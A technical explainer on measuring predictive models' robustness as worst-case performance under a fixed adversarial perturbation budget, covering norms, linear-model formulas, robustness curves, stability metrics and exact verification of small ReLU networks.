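# Worst-case performance under a fixed adversarial budget: a robustness measure for predictive models

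## Models, performance metrics and adversarial perturbations

Worst-case performance under a fixed adversarial budget measures a predictive model's robustness as the lowest performance score that an adversary can cause by changing the model's input by up to a stated amount. Researchers apply it mostly to neural networks that process images, because a change too faint for a person to notice can turn such a network's correct output into a wrong one. Defining the measure requires a model, a score for its output and a rule for how much change counts as small.

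### From an image to a decision

A predictive model is a function that turns input numbers into scores, and a simple rule turns the scores into a decision. One example is a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). It returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the decision is the class with the largest logit.

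Most classifiers also convert the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function, the form that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use for their networks:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model has three classes, cat, dog and truck, with logits 2, 1 and −1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. It keeps the order of the logits, so it never changes the decision. The gap between the two largest logits, here 1, matters most for robustness because an adversary who closes it changes the prediction from cat to dog.

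Semantic segmentation classifies every pixel in an image. The model returns a set of logits for each pixel, and the largest logit determines its class, such as road, car or pedestrian. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich et al., 2025) uses street scenes of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, so the model makes 1,048,576 decisions per image, and a single change to the image can disturb all of them at once.

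### Metrics and losses

A performance metric compares a model's output with the correct answer and gives a number that is higher when the model does better, whereas a loss is lower when the model does better. In the programming library scikit-learn, functions whose names end in "_score" return a value to maximise, and those whose names end in "_error" or "_loss" return a value to minimise. An adversary pushes a metric down and a loss up, so the worst case is a minimum for the metric and a maximum for the loss. Both versions appear in the literature. For instance, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) expresses robustness as a worst-case loss.

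Losses also tend to change smoothly with a model's outputs, whereas a metric can stay constant and then drop suddenly. The usual loss for a classifier, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For the cat above it is 0.35. If the dog logit rises from 1 to 1.9, the loss nearly doubles to 0.67, but the classifier is still right. If the logit rises to 2.1, the loss only increases to 0.77, but the classifier is now wrong. The smooth change in the loss gives a search procedure a slope to follow, so most attacks optimize a loss even when the evaluator cares about the metric.

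The common metric for a classifier is accuracy, the share of test images it classifies correctly. A classifier that gets 90 of 100 images right has an accuracy of 0.90. Segmentation has several metrics, and the same example can illustrate them all. Suppose an endoscopic image has 100 pixels, of which 10 show a polyp (a growth that the doctor is looking for) and 90 show background. The model marks 8 pixels as polyp, and 6 of those are correct.

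| Metric | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | share of pixels with the right class | (6 + 88) / 100 = 0.94 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) for one class | pixels that both the model and the correct answer give to the class, divided by pixels that at least one of them gives to it | polyp: 6 / 12 = 0.50 |
| Mean IoU (mIoU) | average of the IoU over all classes | background: 88 / 94 = 0.94; mean: 0.72 |
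| False negative rate (FNR) | share of the true polyp pixels that the model misses | 4 / 10 = 0.40 |

These metrics can give very different results for the same prediction. A model that labels the entire image as background has a pixel accuracy of 0.90, only 0.04 lower than before, although its IoU for the polyp is 0 and its false negative rate (FNR) is 1. The worst case in pixel accuracy may therefore look mild even when the model misses the whole polyp. Massena and colleagues use the false negative rate to study polyp detection, taking 1 − FNR as the metric so that higher values are better. For the earlier prediction in the example, this value is 0.60.

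### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model err. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term and used an optimisation procedure to find barely visible changes that made image classifiers fail on every sample tried. Random noise was much less effective. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, left handwritten digits hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly, whereas deliberate changes of around 0.06 reduced the attacked network's accuracy to zero.

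Security researchers had a different reason to study the problem, since spammers were already disguising telltale words to get past filters. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. They fixed a maximum distance from the original sample and looked for the lowest detector score within it. This is closer to the measure discussed here than the approach of Szegedy and colleagues, who looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. Biggio and colleagues then raised the limit step by step to see how each classifier performed when the adversary could make larger changes.

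### Norms and budgets

"Slightly" has to become a number. Write δ for the change, that is, the altered input minus the original, with one entry for each input value. A norm turns this list into a single size. The family in common use is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

and the choice of p decides what an adversary with a given budget ε can do to an image.

- **ℓ∞** is the largest single entry of δ. The adversary may touch every pixel, but may move no colour value by more than ε. The result is a faint grain over the whole picture.
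- **ℓ2** is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. The adversary can spread tiny changes everywhere or put a larger one in a few places, though squaring makes large individual changes expensive.
- **ℓ1** is the sum of the absolute changes. It works like a fixed quantity of paint, with no surcharge for putting it all in one spot.
- **ℓ0** counts the pixels that change and ignores by how much. The adversary gets a few pixels and may give them any colour. A count of this sort also suits text: Biggio and colleagues mention a spammer who can alter only so many words before the message loses its sense.

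(Strictly, ℓ0 is not a norm. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) puts this down to the triangle inequality, but the count obeys that rule. It fails on scaling, since a change twice as strong still touches the same number of pixels.)

Two changes to a 32 × 32 colour image show how much the choice matters. One shifts every colour value by 8/255, and the other turns a single black pixel white.

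| Norm | Every value shifts by 8/255 | One pixel goes from black to white |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| ℓ1 | 96.4 | 3 |
| ℓ0 (in pixels) | 1,024 | 1 |

The single-pixel change and the shift are practically the same size in ℓ2. In ℓ∞ the single-pixel change is about 32 times as large as the shift, while in ℓ1 and ℓ0 the shift is larger. A budget is therefore meaningful only if its norm is specified.

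The 255 in 8/255 comes from image files, which usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Evaluation software divides by that range; *Foolbox* (2017), a Python toolbox for robustness tests, does so to make distances independent of the input's scale. A budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞ lets the adversary raise or lower the red, green and blue values of every pixel by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, but a value of 3 can only range from 0 to 11, because values in the altered image must stay between 0 and 255.

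This is the most common setting for CIFAR images, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026). At this setting, an ordinary network examined in the paper has a robust accuracy of 0%, meaning that for every test image, at least one allowed change leads to a wrong label. Its accuracy on unchanged images is 94.78%. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a network for large photographs, misclassify images with an even smaller change, altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel (1/255).

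The ε-ball around an input x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. For a small photograph with 3,072 colour values, the ℓ∞ ball is a box with 3,072 dimensions. If colour values must be whole numbers from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 options for each value, so the ball contains up to 17³⁰⁷² images, a number with 3,780 digits.

### The threat model

A threat model states what an adversary wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness without one is either impossible or trivial to refute. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by similar criteria and by the stage of a system's life at which they happen.

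Here the attack happens at prediction time, and the adversary cannot change the training data or the model's parameters. Specialists call this evasion, as opposed to poisoning, which corrupts the training data; *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey, covers both. The adversary may replace the input with any point in the ε-ball around it and tries to make the metric as low as possible. Any error serves this aim, whereas an adversary who wants a specific error, such as a cat classified as a truck, will often need a larger budget.

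The measure does not depend on what the adversary knows, because the minimum performance over the ball is the same whether or not anyone can find it. Knowledge matters in practice, since an attacker with full access to the model can search for that minimum far better than one who sees only the model's outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume full access, because a model that withstands a fully informed adversary also withstands a less informed one, but the reverse does not follow.

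The usual definition also assumes, as Carlini and colleagues note, that the correct label is the same at every point of the ball. If the original photograph shows a cat, "cat" remains the right label for every perturbed version within the budget. This assumption becomes less reliable as the budget grows. It is also specific to tasks like image recognition. For malware, the size of the change may hardly matter, as long as the altered program still does its damage.

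Planning for the worst of a set of possible disturbances predates its use in neural networks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trace their formula, the maximum of the loss over allowed perturbations, to a tradition in robust optimization that began with the statistician Abraham Wald.

No computer can try 17³⁰⁷² images one by one, so researchers study the worst case in several other ways. Proofs from the definition establish what must hold for any model. Exact verification computes the worst-case value over the whole ball, but mainly for small networks. Sampling and attacks give an upper bound, because they evaluate the model at actual points of the ball and the minimum cannot be higher than the lowest value they find. Certificates give a lower bound by proving that the metric cannot fall below a stated number anywhere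 in the ball. Other studies examine the budget itself, to test whether the ball contains the changes that matter and whether the correct answer is the same throughout it.

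## The definition and what can be proved from it

In December 2025 Massena and colleagues stated the measure in a general form. For an input X with correct answer Y, the worst-case performance at budget ε is

$$h_\epsilon(X,Y) = \min_{\tilde X \in \mathcal{B}_p^\epsilon(X)} h\big(f(\tilde X),\, Y\big)$$

In the formula, X̃ is an altered input, f is the trained model, and f(X̃) is the model's output for it. The metric h scores that output against the correct answer, Y, which has no tilde because it does not change when the input is altered. 𝓑 is the ε-ball around X in the chosen ℓp norm, and the minimum is the lowest score over all valid inputs in that ball.

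Massena and colleagues needed the formula for segmentation, but it works for any model with a score, and a special case is much older. For a single classified image, let h be 1 if the predicted label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum is then 1 if the model is right at every point of the ball and 0 otherwise. The average of this minimum over a test set is the robust accuracy. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of samples whose prediction stays correct under any perturbation of size at most ε. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses the complement, the robust classification error, which is the probability that the ball contains at least one point the classifier gets wrong.

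### Why a minimum, and when a maximum

The definition uses a minimum because it assumes a metric for which higher is better. For a loss L, the minimum must be replaced by a maximum. The two conventions are equivalent, because the minimum of −L is minus the maximum of L. Schmidt and colleagues use a training objective that contains both operations. The inner maximum of the loss over the ball describes the adversary, while the outer minimum is taken over the model's parameters.

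Mixing them up gives a wrong number that can look plausible. Take a linear regression that multiplies three inputs by the weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and adds up the results. For the input (1.5, 0.5, 1) it predicts 3.0. The correct answer is 3.5, so the residual is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25. An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 may move each input by 0.1. To push the prediction further below the truth, the adversary lowers the two inputs with positive weights and raises the one with the negative weight, which gives (1.4, 0.6, 0.9) and a prediction of 2.65. The prediction has fallen by 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, that is, 0.1 times their ℓ1 norm of 3.5, so the worst squared error is

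$$(0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5)^2 = 0.85^2 = 0.7225$$

Someone who puts the squared error into the formula for h_ε but keeps the minimum will get (0.5 − 0.35)² = 0.0225 instead. This is the best case, in which the adversary helps the model by changing the input to (1.6, 0.4, 1.1). The reader can spot the mistake because this error is smaller than the error on the unchanged input. With a budget of 0.2, the same mistake would give an error of 0, because the adversary could cancel the whole residual, while the true worst case is 1.2² = 1.44.

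The false negative rate (FNR) needs the same care, so Massena and colleagues replace it with 1 − FNR. Suppose the most damaging allowed change to the earlier endoscopic image reduces the number of polyp pixels the model finds from 6 out of 10 to 3. The worst-case value of 1 − FNR is then 0.3, a false negative rate of 0.7. Minimising the false negative rate directly would give at most the clean value of 0.4, however vulnerable the model was.

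Any strictly decreasing function of a loss can serve as the metric, since it reaches its minimum at the input where the loss is highest. Accuracy is not such a function of cross-entropy. Suppose the ball around a cat photograph contains one altered image to which the model assigns 40% cat, 30% dog and 30% truck, and another to which it assigns 45% cat and 55% dog. The cross-entropy is higher on the first image (0.92 against 0.80), but the model classifies that image correctly and misclassifies the second. Measuring accuracy only where the loss is highest would therefore miss the error.

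### A linear classifier, worked through

The worst case has an exact formula in a linear model, and a small example shows how the norm, the budget and the weights interact.

Suppose a classifier with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, computes a score w·x + b and predicts its sign. The margin is the score multiplied by the correct label, so it is positive when the classifier is right. The weights are again (2, −1, 0.5), the correct label is +1, and the margin on the unchanged input is 1.2. The margin is itself a performance metric, since higher is better, and its worst case is its lowest value in the ball.

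A change δ turns the margin into 1.2 + w·δ. The adversary wants w·δ to be as negative as possible, and because the ball is symmetric around the original input, the most negative value is minus the largest positive one. Under an ℓ∞ budget, no entry of δ can exceed ε in size, so each product w_iδ_i is at most ε|w_i|. Choosing δ_i = ε·sign(w_i) reaches that limit for all entries at once. The total is an identity that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, also gives:

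$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} w\cdot\delta = \epsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

The lowest margin in the example is therefore 1.2 − 3.5ε. At ε = 0.3 it is 0.15, so the classifier is right at every point of the ball. At ε = 0.4 it is −0.2, so at least one allowed change produces a wrong label. The lowest margin reaches zero at ε = 1.2 / 3.5, or about 0.343, which is the robustness radius for this input.

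Other norms work the same way once the right measure of the weights replaces the ℓ1 norm. That measure is the dual norm, written ‖w‖\*, which is the largest value that w·δ can take when δ has size at most 1. As Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, point out, the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1 and the dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself. They prove the general formulas for a single example:

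$$\text{worst squared error} = \big(|\text{residual}| + \epsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2, \qquad \text{worst margin} = \text{margin} - \epsilon\|w\|_*$$

*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) outlines the proof in two steps. First, by Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| is at most the dual norm of w times the norm of δ, which limits the damage. Second, one constructs a δ for which the two sides are equal, so the adversary can reach that limit. The first step alone would give only a certificate, and the second shows that the value is exact. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) gives the construction for each norm; for ℓ∞ it is the sign pattern used above.

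| Norm of the budget | Dual norm of the weights | Robustness radius | Change that brings the margin to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1: 3.5 | 0.343 | (−0.343, +0.343, −0.343) |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2: 2.291 | 0.524 | (−0.457, +0.229, −0.114) |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞: 2 | 0.600 | (−0.6, 0, 0) |

An ℓ1 adversary uses its whole budget on the input with the largest weight. An ℓ2 adversary changes each input in proportion to its weight, and an ℓ∞ adversary changes every input by the same amount.

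(All of this supposes that the inputs may take any value. If an input is a brightness between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.1, nobody can lower it by 0.343. The true worst case may then be milder than the formula, which remains a valid lower bound on the margin.)

An example with three inputs is too small to show what happens in an image. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 inputs and every weight is 0.01, so that no single input matters much. A budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞ lets the adversary move the score by 0.01 × 3,072 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.017. The ratio is about 55, the square root of 3,072. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves similarly that, in ℓ2, a linear classifier is more robust to random noise than to adversarial changes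 by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of inputs. This fits the early experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, in which heavy noise did less harm than faint deliberate changes, although their networks were not linear.

### What holds for every model

Some facts need nothing beyond the definition, so they hold for a network with a billion parameters as well as for three weights.

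With a budget of zero, worst-case performance equals clean performance. Only the zero change has size zero, so the ball contains X and nothing else, and the minimum over a single value is that value:

$$h_0(X,Y) = h(f(X),Y)$$

Worst-case performance also never rises when the budget grows. If ε₁ ≤ ε₂, every input within ε₁ of X is also within ε₂ of it, so the larger ball contains the smaller one. A minimum over more candidates can stay the same or fall, but it cannot rise:

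$$\epsilon_1 \le \epsilon_2 \;\Rightarrow\; h_{\epsilon_2}(X,Y) \le h_{\epsilon_1}(X,Y)$$

Setting ε₁ = 0 shows that worst-case performance never exceeds clean performance, since the adversary can always leave the input unchanged. If a model scores higher under attack than without one, the evaluation has therefore not found the worst case.

Clean performance is an upper bound on worst-case performance, but it provides no lower bound. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with small square images that contain either one vertical or one horizontal line. They add a small number a to every pixel of the vertical images and subtract it from every pixel of the horizontal ones. A linear classifier that only sums the pixels then classifies every image correctly for any positive a, without taking account of the lines. But an adversary who may shift each pixel by slightly more than a can reverse all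 its decisions. With a = 0.01, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.011 reduces the accuracy from 1 to 0, and the required budget shrinks with a. Better training of a linear classifier would not help, since Fawzi and colleagues show that no linear classifier with perfect accuracy on this task has a larger average ℓ2 distance to its boundary. For 2 × 2 images, they also derive a quadratic classifier that captures the direction of the line, and the smallest change that fools it is visible.

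Nested balls also allow comparisons between norms. The ℓ∞ size of a change is at most its ℓ2 size, which is at most its ℓ1 size. At the same ε, the ℓ∞ ball therefore contains the ℓ2 ball, which contains the ℓ1 ball, so worst-case performance is lowest in ℓ∞ and highest in ℓ1. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) concludes that showing robustness in ℓ∞ is enough to show it in the others. This is correct at equal budgets, but the resulting ℓ2 guarantee is weak. A proof for 8/255 in ℓ∞ carries over to an ℓ2 budget of only 0.031, although the ℓ∞ ball contains changes with an ℓ2 size of 1.74. The proof does not cover most of the ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74, which lies outside the ℓ∞ ball.

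### When the minimum exists

The definition of h_ε uses "min", which assumes that some input in the ball produces the lowest score. A set of numbers may have no smallest member. The numbers greater than 0, for example, have none, but they do have an infimum of 0, the greatest number that none of them falls below.

For the usual metrics, the minimum exists however irregular the model is, because these metrics take only finitely many values and any non-empty finite set of numbers has a smallest member. Accuracy on one image is either 0 or 1, for example, and pixel accuracy on an image with 100 pixels takes at most 101 values. The minimum also exists when there are only finitely many possible inputs, as with images whose colour values are whole numbers.

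Proving that a minimum exists takes a different argument when the metric has a continuous range, as the probability of the correct class does. The ball is bounded, and it is closed because it includes the inputs at distance exactly ε. In a finite-dimensional space, a continuous function on a non-empty, closed and bounded set reaches its minimum. Networks built from the standard layers are continuous functions, so their logits reach a minimum on the ball, as does any score that depends continuously on the logits.

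The minimum may not exist when a continuous-valued score has jumps. Suppose a model takes a single number, the original input is 0 and the budget is 1. Let the score be 1 − x̃ for inputs between 0 and 1, and 1 everywhere else in the ball. The score approaches 0 as the adversary moves x̃ towards 1, but jumps back up to 1 at x̃ = 1. No allowed input scores 0, so there is no minimum, and h_ε has to be the infimum, 0. The proofs above need only a small adjustment, because the infimum, like the minimum, cannot be higher over a larger set.

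### The reverse question

An engineer may know how much performance a system can afford to lose and want to know how large an attack would have to be to cause that loss. Massena and colleagues formulate this as a second question, alongside the one about the worst performance at a given budget. They answer it with the generalized robustness radius:

$$R_\kappa(X,Y) = \inf\{\epsilon \ge 0 \;:\; \exists\, \tilde X \in \mathcal{B}_p^\epsilon(X) \text{ with } \kappa[h(f(\tilde X),Y)] = 1\}$$

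Here κ is the degradation objective, a rule that returns 1 when the adversary has succeeded and 0 otherwise. The rule can be absolute, such as "pixel accuracy is at most 0.50", or relative to clean performance, such as "accuracy has fallen to half of its original value". R_κ is the smallest budget at which the adversary can succeed, or more exactly the infimum of such budgets. For a classifier, if success means a wrong label, R_κ reduces to the ordinary robustness radius.

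Both questions were studied earlier in classification. *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) lists the older names: adversarial frequency for the measurement at a fixed ε, pointwise robustness for the minimum distance from one input to an adversarial example, and adversarial severity for the expected value of that distance. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) describes the average distance as one of the original definitions of adversarial robustness.

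When success means that the metric is at or below a threshold γ, R_κ and h_ε contain the same information. The ball contains an input that scores γ or less exactly when the lowest score in the ball is γ or less, so

$$R_\kappa = \inf\{\epsilon \ge 0 : h_\epsilon \le \gamma\}$$

Worst-case performance never rises as the budget grows, so it is above γ for budgets below R_κ and at most γ for budgets beyond R_κ. In the linear example, the lowest margin is 1.2 − 3.5ε. A budget of 0.2 therefore gives a margin of 0.5, and solving the same equation for the budget at which the margin falls to 0.5 gives 0.2.

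Segmentation metrics fall in steps, and the two readings still agree. Take the ten polyp pixels again, with invented numbers for the worst case:

| Budget | Polyp pixels found in the worst case | Worst-case 1 − FNR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 up to, not including, 0.05 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 up to, not including, 0.12 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.12 up to, not including, 0.30 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.30 and above | 0 | 0 |

At a budget of 0.10, the worst-case value of the metric is 0.5. The adversary needs a budget of 0.12 to bring the metric down to 0.4 or less, and that budget brings it down to 0.3. Several thresholds can share one radius because the curve skips the values between its steps.

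The relation depends on the type of objective. The definition allows any rule κ, including "the metric lies between 0.35 and 0.45". The worst-case curve is not enough to determine the budget at which an adversary first achieves that objective, because it records only the lowest score in each ball.

### The boundary

If the classifier gets an input right and the input's robustness radius is R, then h_ε is 1 for every budget below R and 0 for every budget above it. For an input the classifier already gets wrong, R is 0 and h_ε is 0 at every budget. If no change of any size produces an error, R is infinite. This happens, for example, when a classifier gives every input the same label and that label is correct for the input in question.

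At ε = R, the value of h_R depends on how the classifier treats ties. In the linear example, the lowest margin is zero when ε = 1.2 / 3.5. If the classifier predicts +1 for a score of zero, no change of size R causes an error, so h_R = 1, but every larger budget allows an error. This is why the radius has to be an infimum. If the classifier predicts −1 for a score of zero, a change of size R does cause an error, so h_R = 0.

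Most authors settle the point by convention. Fawzi and colleagues assume that a score of exactly zero flips the label. Scionis and colleagues count an input as robust only when its smallest misclassifying change is strictly larger than ε, and *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise calls a point ε-robust if its radius exceeds ε. The choice rarely affects results for real-valued inputs, but it can for images with whole-number colour values, where the smallest misclassifying change may be exactly 8/255. An adversary with a budget of 8/255 can make that change, so the image has to count as a failure. An evaluator who counts an image as robust when its smallest misclassifying change is "at least ε" instead of "more than ε" will report too high a robust accuracy.

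Thresholds on a metric raise the same issue. Massena and colleagues write the objective for pixel accuracy as "at most γ" in one place and "below γ" in another. On an image with 100 pixels and γ = 0.90, the adversary must cause 10 errors under the first rule and 11 under the second, so the radius can differ.

### The robustness curve

Plotting worst-case performance against the budget gives a robustness curve. Göpfert and colleagues proposed it in 2019 as a way to separate the analysis of robustness from the choice of one threshold. Their version plots the error, so it starts at the ordinary error rate and rises, while the version in Scionis and colleagues plots robust accuracy and falls:

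$$\rho^\star(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\|\delta^\star(x)\|_p > \epsilon\,\big]$$

Here 𝓓 is the test set, δ\*(x) is the smallest change that makes the model misclassify x, and the indicator 𝟏 is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula counts the inputs whose radius is larger than the budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) defines the curve for any distance function, not only for norms.

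Suppose a test set has five images with radii 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.11, and that a change exactly as large as an image's radius is enough to cause an error. The image with radius 0 is wrong from the start, so the curve begins at a clean accuracy of 0.8. It drops to 0.6 at a budget of 0.02, to 0.2 at 0.05 and to 0 at 0.11. The curve gives the robust accuracy at any budget, and it can also be used to find the budget at which the model falls to a given robust accuracy. The area under it is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.046. This equals the average of the five radii, because an image with radius R adds one fifth to the height of the curve over a stretch of length R. The average minimum distance therefore summarizes the whole curve, and two models with very different robust accuracy at 0.03 can have the same average. Curves of different models can also cross, so a ranking may depend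 on the budget.

The effect of the norm on the curve depends on the shape of the decision boundary. For a linear classifier, each radius is the size of the original score divided by the dual norm of the weights. Changing the norm therefore multiplies every radius by the same factor, and Göpfert and colleagues prove that the curves for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ are stretched copies of one another. This no longer holds when the boundary is curved. In their example, points lie on both sides of a parabola, all at ℓ2 distance 1 from it. The ℓ2 error curve jumps from 0 to 1 at a single budget, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves climb gradually because the same points lie at various distances in those norms. Linear examples are good for checking formulas, but they make the norm seem less important than it is.

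### Stability: the version without a correct answer

Everything so far requires Y, which an evaluator has for a test set but a hospital does not have for a new patient's image. Massena and colleagues therefore add a metric that compares the model with itself. Stability is the share of pixels, in the whole image or in a chosen part of it, whose predicted class is the same for the changed input as for the unchanged one:

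$$h_{\text{stab}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\omega\in S} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat Y_\omega = \hat Y^{*}_\omega\big]$$

S is the set of pixels under study, Ŷ is the prediction for the changed image, and Ŷ\* is the prediction for the original. Higher stability is better, so the worst case is again a minimum over the ball, and all the earlier proofs apply. At ε = 0, stability is always 1 because the two predictions are identical. A doctor could take S to be the pixels that the model has marked as polyp and ask how large a change it would take to remove most of those marks.

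For classifiers the same idea is older than the work on segmentation. Göpfert and colleagues define both an error curve and a "margin curve", which counts the inputs whose label can change at all. The distance that Fawzi and colleagues study is likewise the smallest change that flips the output, whatever the true label. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) notes the practical advantage, which is that such a distance can be estimated on unlabelled data. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) considers whether any input within ε of the original leads to a different output, and proves an upper bound on this kind of robustness:

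$$R_{\text{class}} \le 1 - \mathbb{P}\big(h(X)\ne h(X') \text{ and } d(X,X')\le\epsilon\big)$$

Here h is the model's decision, d is the distance, and X and X′ are two inputs drawn independently from the same distribution. If X and X′ lie within ε of each other but receive different outputs, the output changes within the ε-ball around X, so X is not stable. The bound is easy to estimate but often weak. For example, two photographs picked at random are almost never within 8/255 of each other, so the right-hand side is close to 1 even for a very fragile model.

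A stable model may be wrong. A classifier that always answers "cat" has a stability of 1 at every budget, and on a test set with equal numbers of cats and dogs its robust accuracy is 0.5. The link between the two quantities follows from the definitions. A classifier is right throughout the ball exactly when it is right on the original input and its output never changes within the ball. Write A for clean accuracy and S_ε for the share of inputs with a stable label. The robust accuracy then satisfies

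$$A + S_\epsilon - 1 \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \min(A, S_\epsilon)$$

If a model has a clean accuracy of 0.95 and a stable share of 0.90, its robust accuracy lies between 0.85 and 0.90. The exact value depends on how many of the unstable inputs the model already gets wrong.

For pixel accuracy, the lower limit also holds for a single image, because every correctly labeled pixel whose predicted label does not change is still correct. The upper limit does not hold, because an adversary might be able to change many predicted labels only in ways that correct as many errors as they introduce. Worst-case stability would then be low, while worst-case pixel accuracy would stay at its clean value.

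## Exact values from the verification of small networks

A linear classifier has a formula for its worst case, and many neural networks are linear in pieces. Their basic unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), computes ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). It is on when it passes on a positive input and off when it returns 0. Once every unit's state is fixed, only multiplication by weights and addition remain, so the logits are a linear function of the input. An exact verifier finds the lowest margin across all combinations of states that can occur in the ball, which is the worst case.

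### A network with two units

Take a network with one input, two ReLUs and the margin

$$m(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.5$$

The original input is x = 0, where the margin is 0.5, and the adversary has a budget of 0.4.

Interval arithmetic bounds the margin with the least computation, by carrying a range of possible values through the network. The input lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so ReLU(x + 1) lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and ReLU(x) between 0 and 0.4. Taking the worst end of each range gives a lower bound of 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.3, which does not determine whether the true minimum is positive or negative. The bound combines values that cannot occur together, since ReLU(x + 1) is 0.6 only at x = −0.4 and ReLU(x) is 0.4 only at x = 0.4.

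Splitting the ball at x = 0 removes the problem. ReLU(x + 1) is active throughout the ball, so only the state of ReLU(x) is undetermined.

| Part of the ball | State of ReLU(x) | Margin | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 to 0 | off | x + 0.5 | 0.1, at x = −0.4 |
| 0 to 0.4 | on | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The exact worst-case margin is 0.1, so the prediction is robust at this budget. The margin only reaches zero at x = −0.5, so the robustness radius is 0.5.

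### Mixed-integer programs and branch and bound

Optimization software can do the same for thousands of units if each on/off state becomes a variable. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe a unit y = ReLU(z), whose input is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, by these constraints:

$$y \ge 0,\quad y \ge z,\quad y \le u\,a,\quad y \le z - l(1-a),\quad a \in \{0,1\}$$

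If a = 0, the constraints require y = 0 and z ≤ 0, so the unit is off. If a = 1, they require y = z and z ≥ 0, so the unit is on. The network's other operations are linear equations, and an ℓ∞ ball is a set of linear inequalities. Minimising the margin under all these constraints is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For robust accuracy, the solver can stop as soon as it has determined whether the lowest margin is negative.

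The whole-number requirement makes the problem hard. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly. This relaxation includes every feasible solution of the original program, so its minimum is a valid lower bound. In the example, adding the two upper limits on y gives ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.2, so m(x) ≥ 0.5x + 0.3. The lowest value of that line in the ball is 0.1, which in this case is the exact minimum.

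The relaxation is less accurate for the margin ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.2) + 0.25 over the same ball. The true minimum is 0.05, but the relaxation gives −0.05, so the solver has to branch on one of the units, here ReLU(x). If ReLU(x) is on, both units are on and the margin is 0.05 throughout that branch. If ReLU(x) is off, x cannot exceed 0, which narrows the range of x + 0.2, and the relaxation also gives 0.05. The solver therefore finds the exact minimum without splitting on ReLU(x + 0.2).

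Branch and bound repeats these steps on a larger scale. The solver stores the lowest margin it has found at any actual input, which is an upper bound on the minimum. It computes a lower bound for each part of the problem, discards the parts whose lower bound is not below the stored margin, and splits the rest. When no parts are left, the stored margin is the exact minimum. If time runs out first, the minimum lies between the smallest lower bound among the remaining parts and the stored margin.

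### Why the cost can grow exponentially

Each unit whose state is undetermined can double the number of cases, so n such units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Better software is unlikely to remove this growth for all networks, because hard logic problems can be expressed as verification problems.

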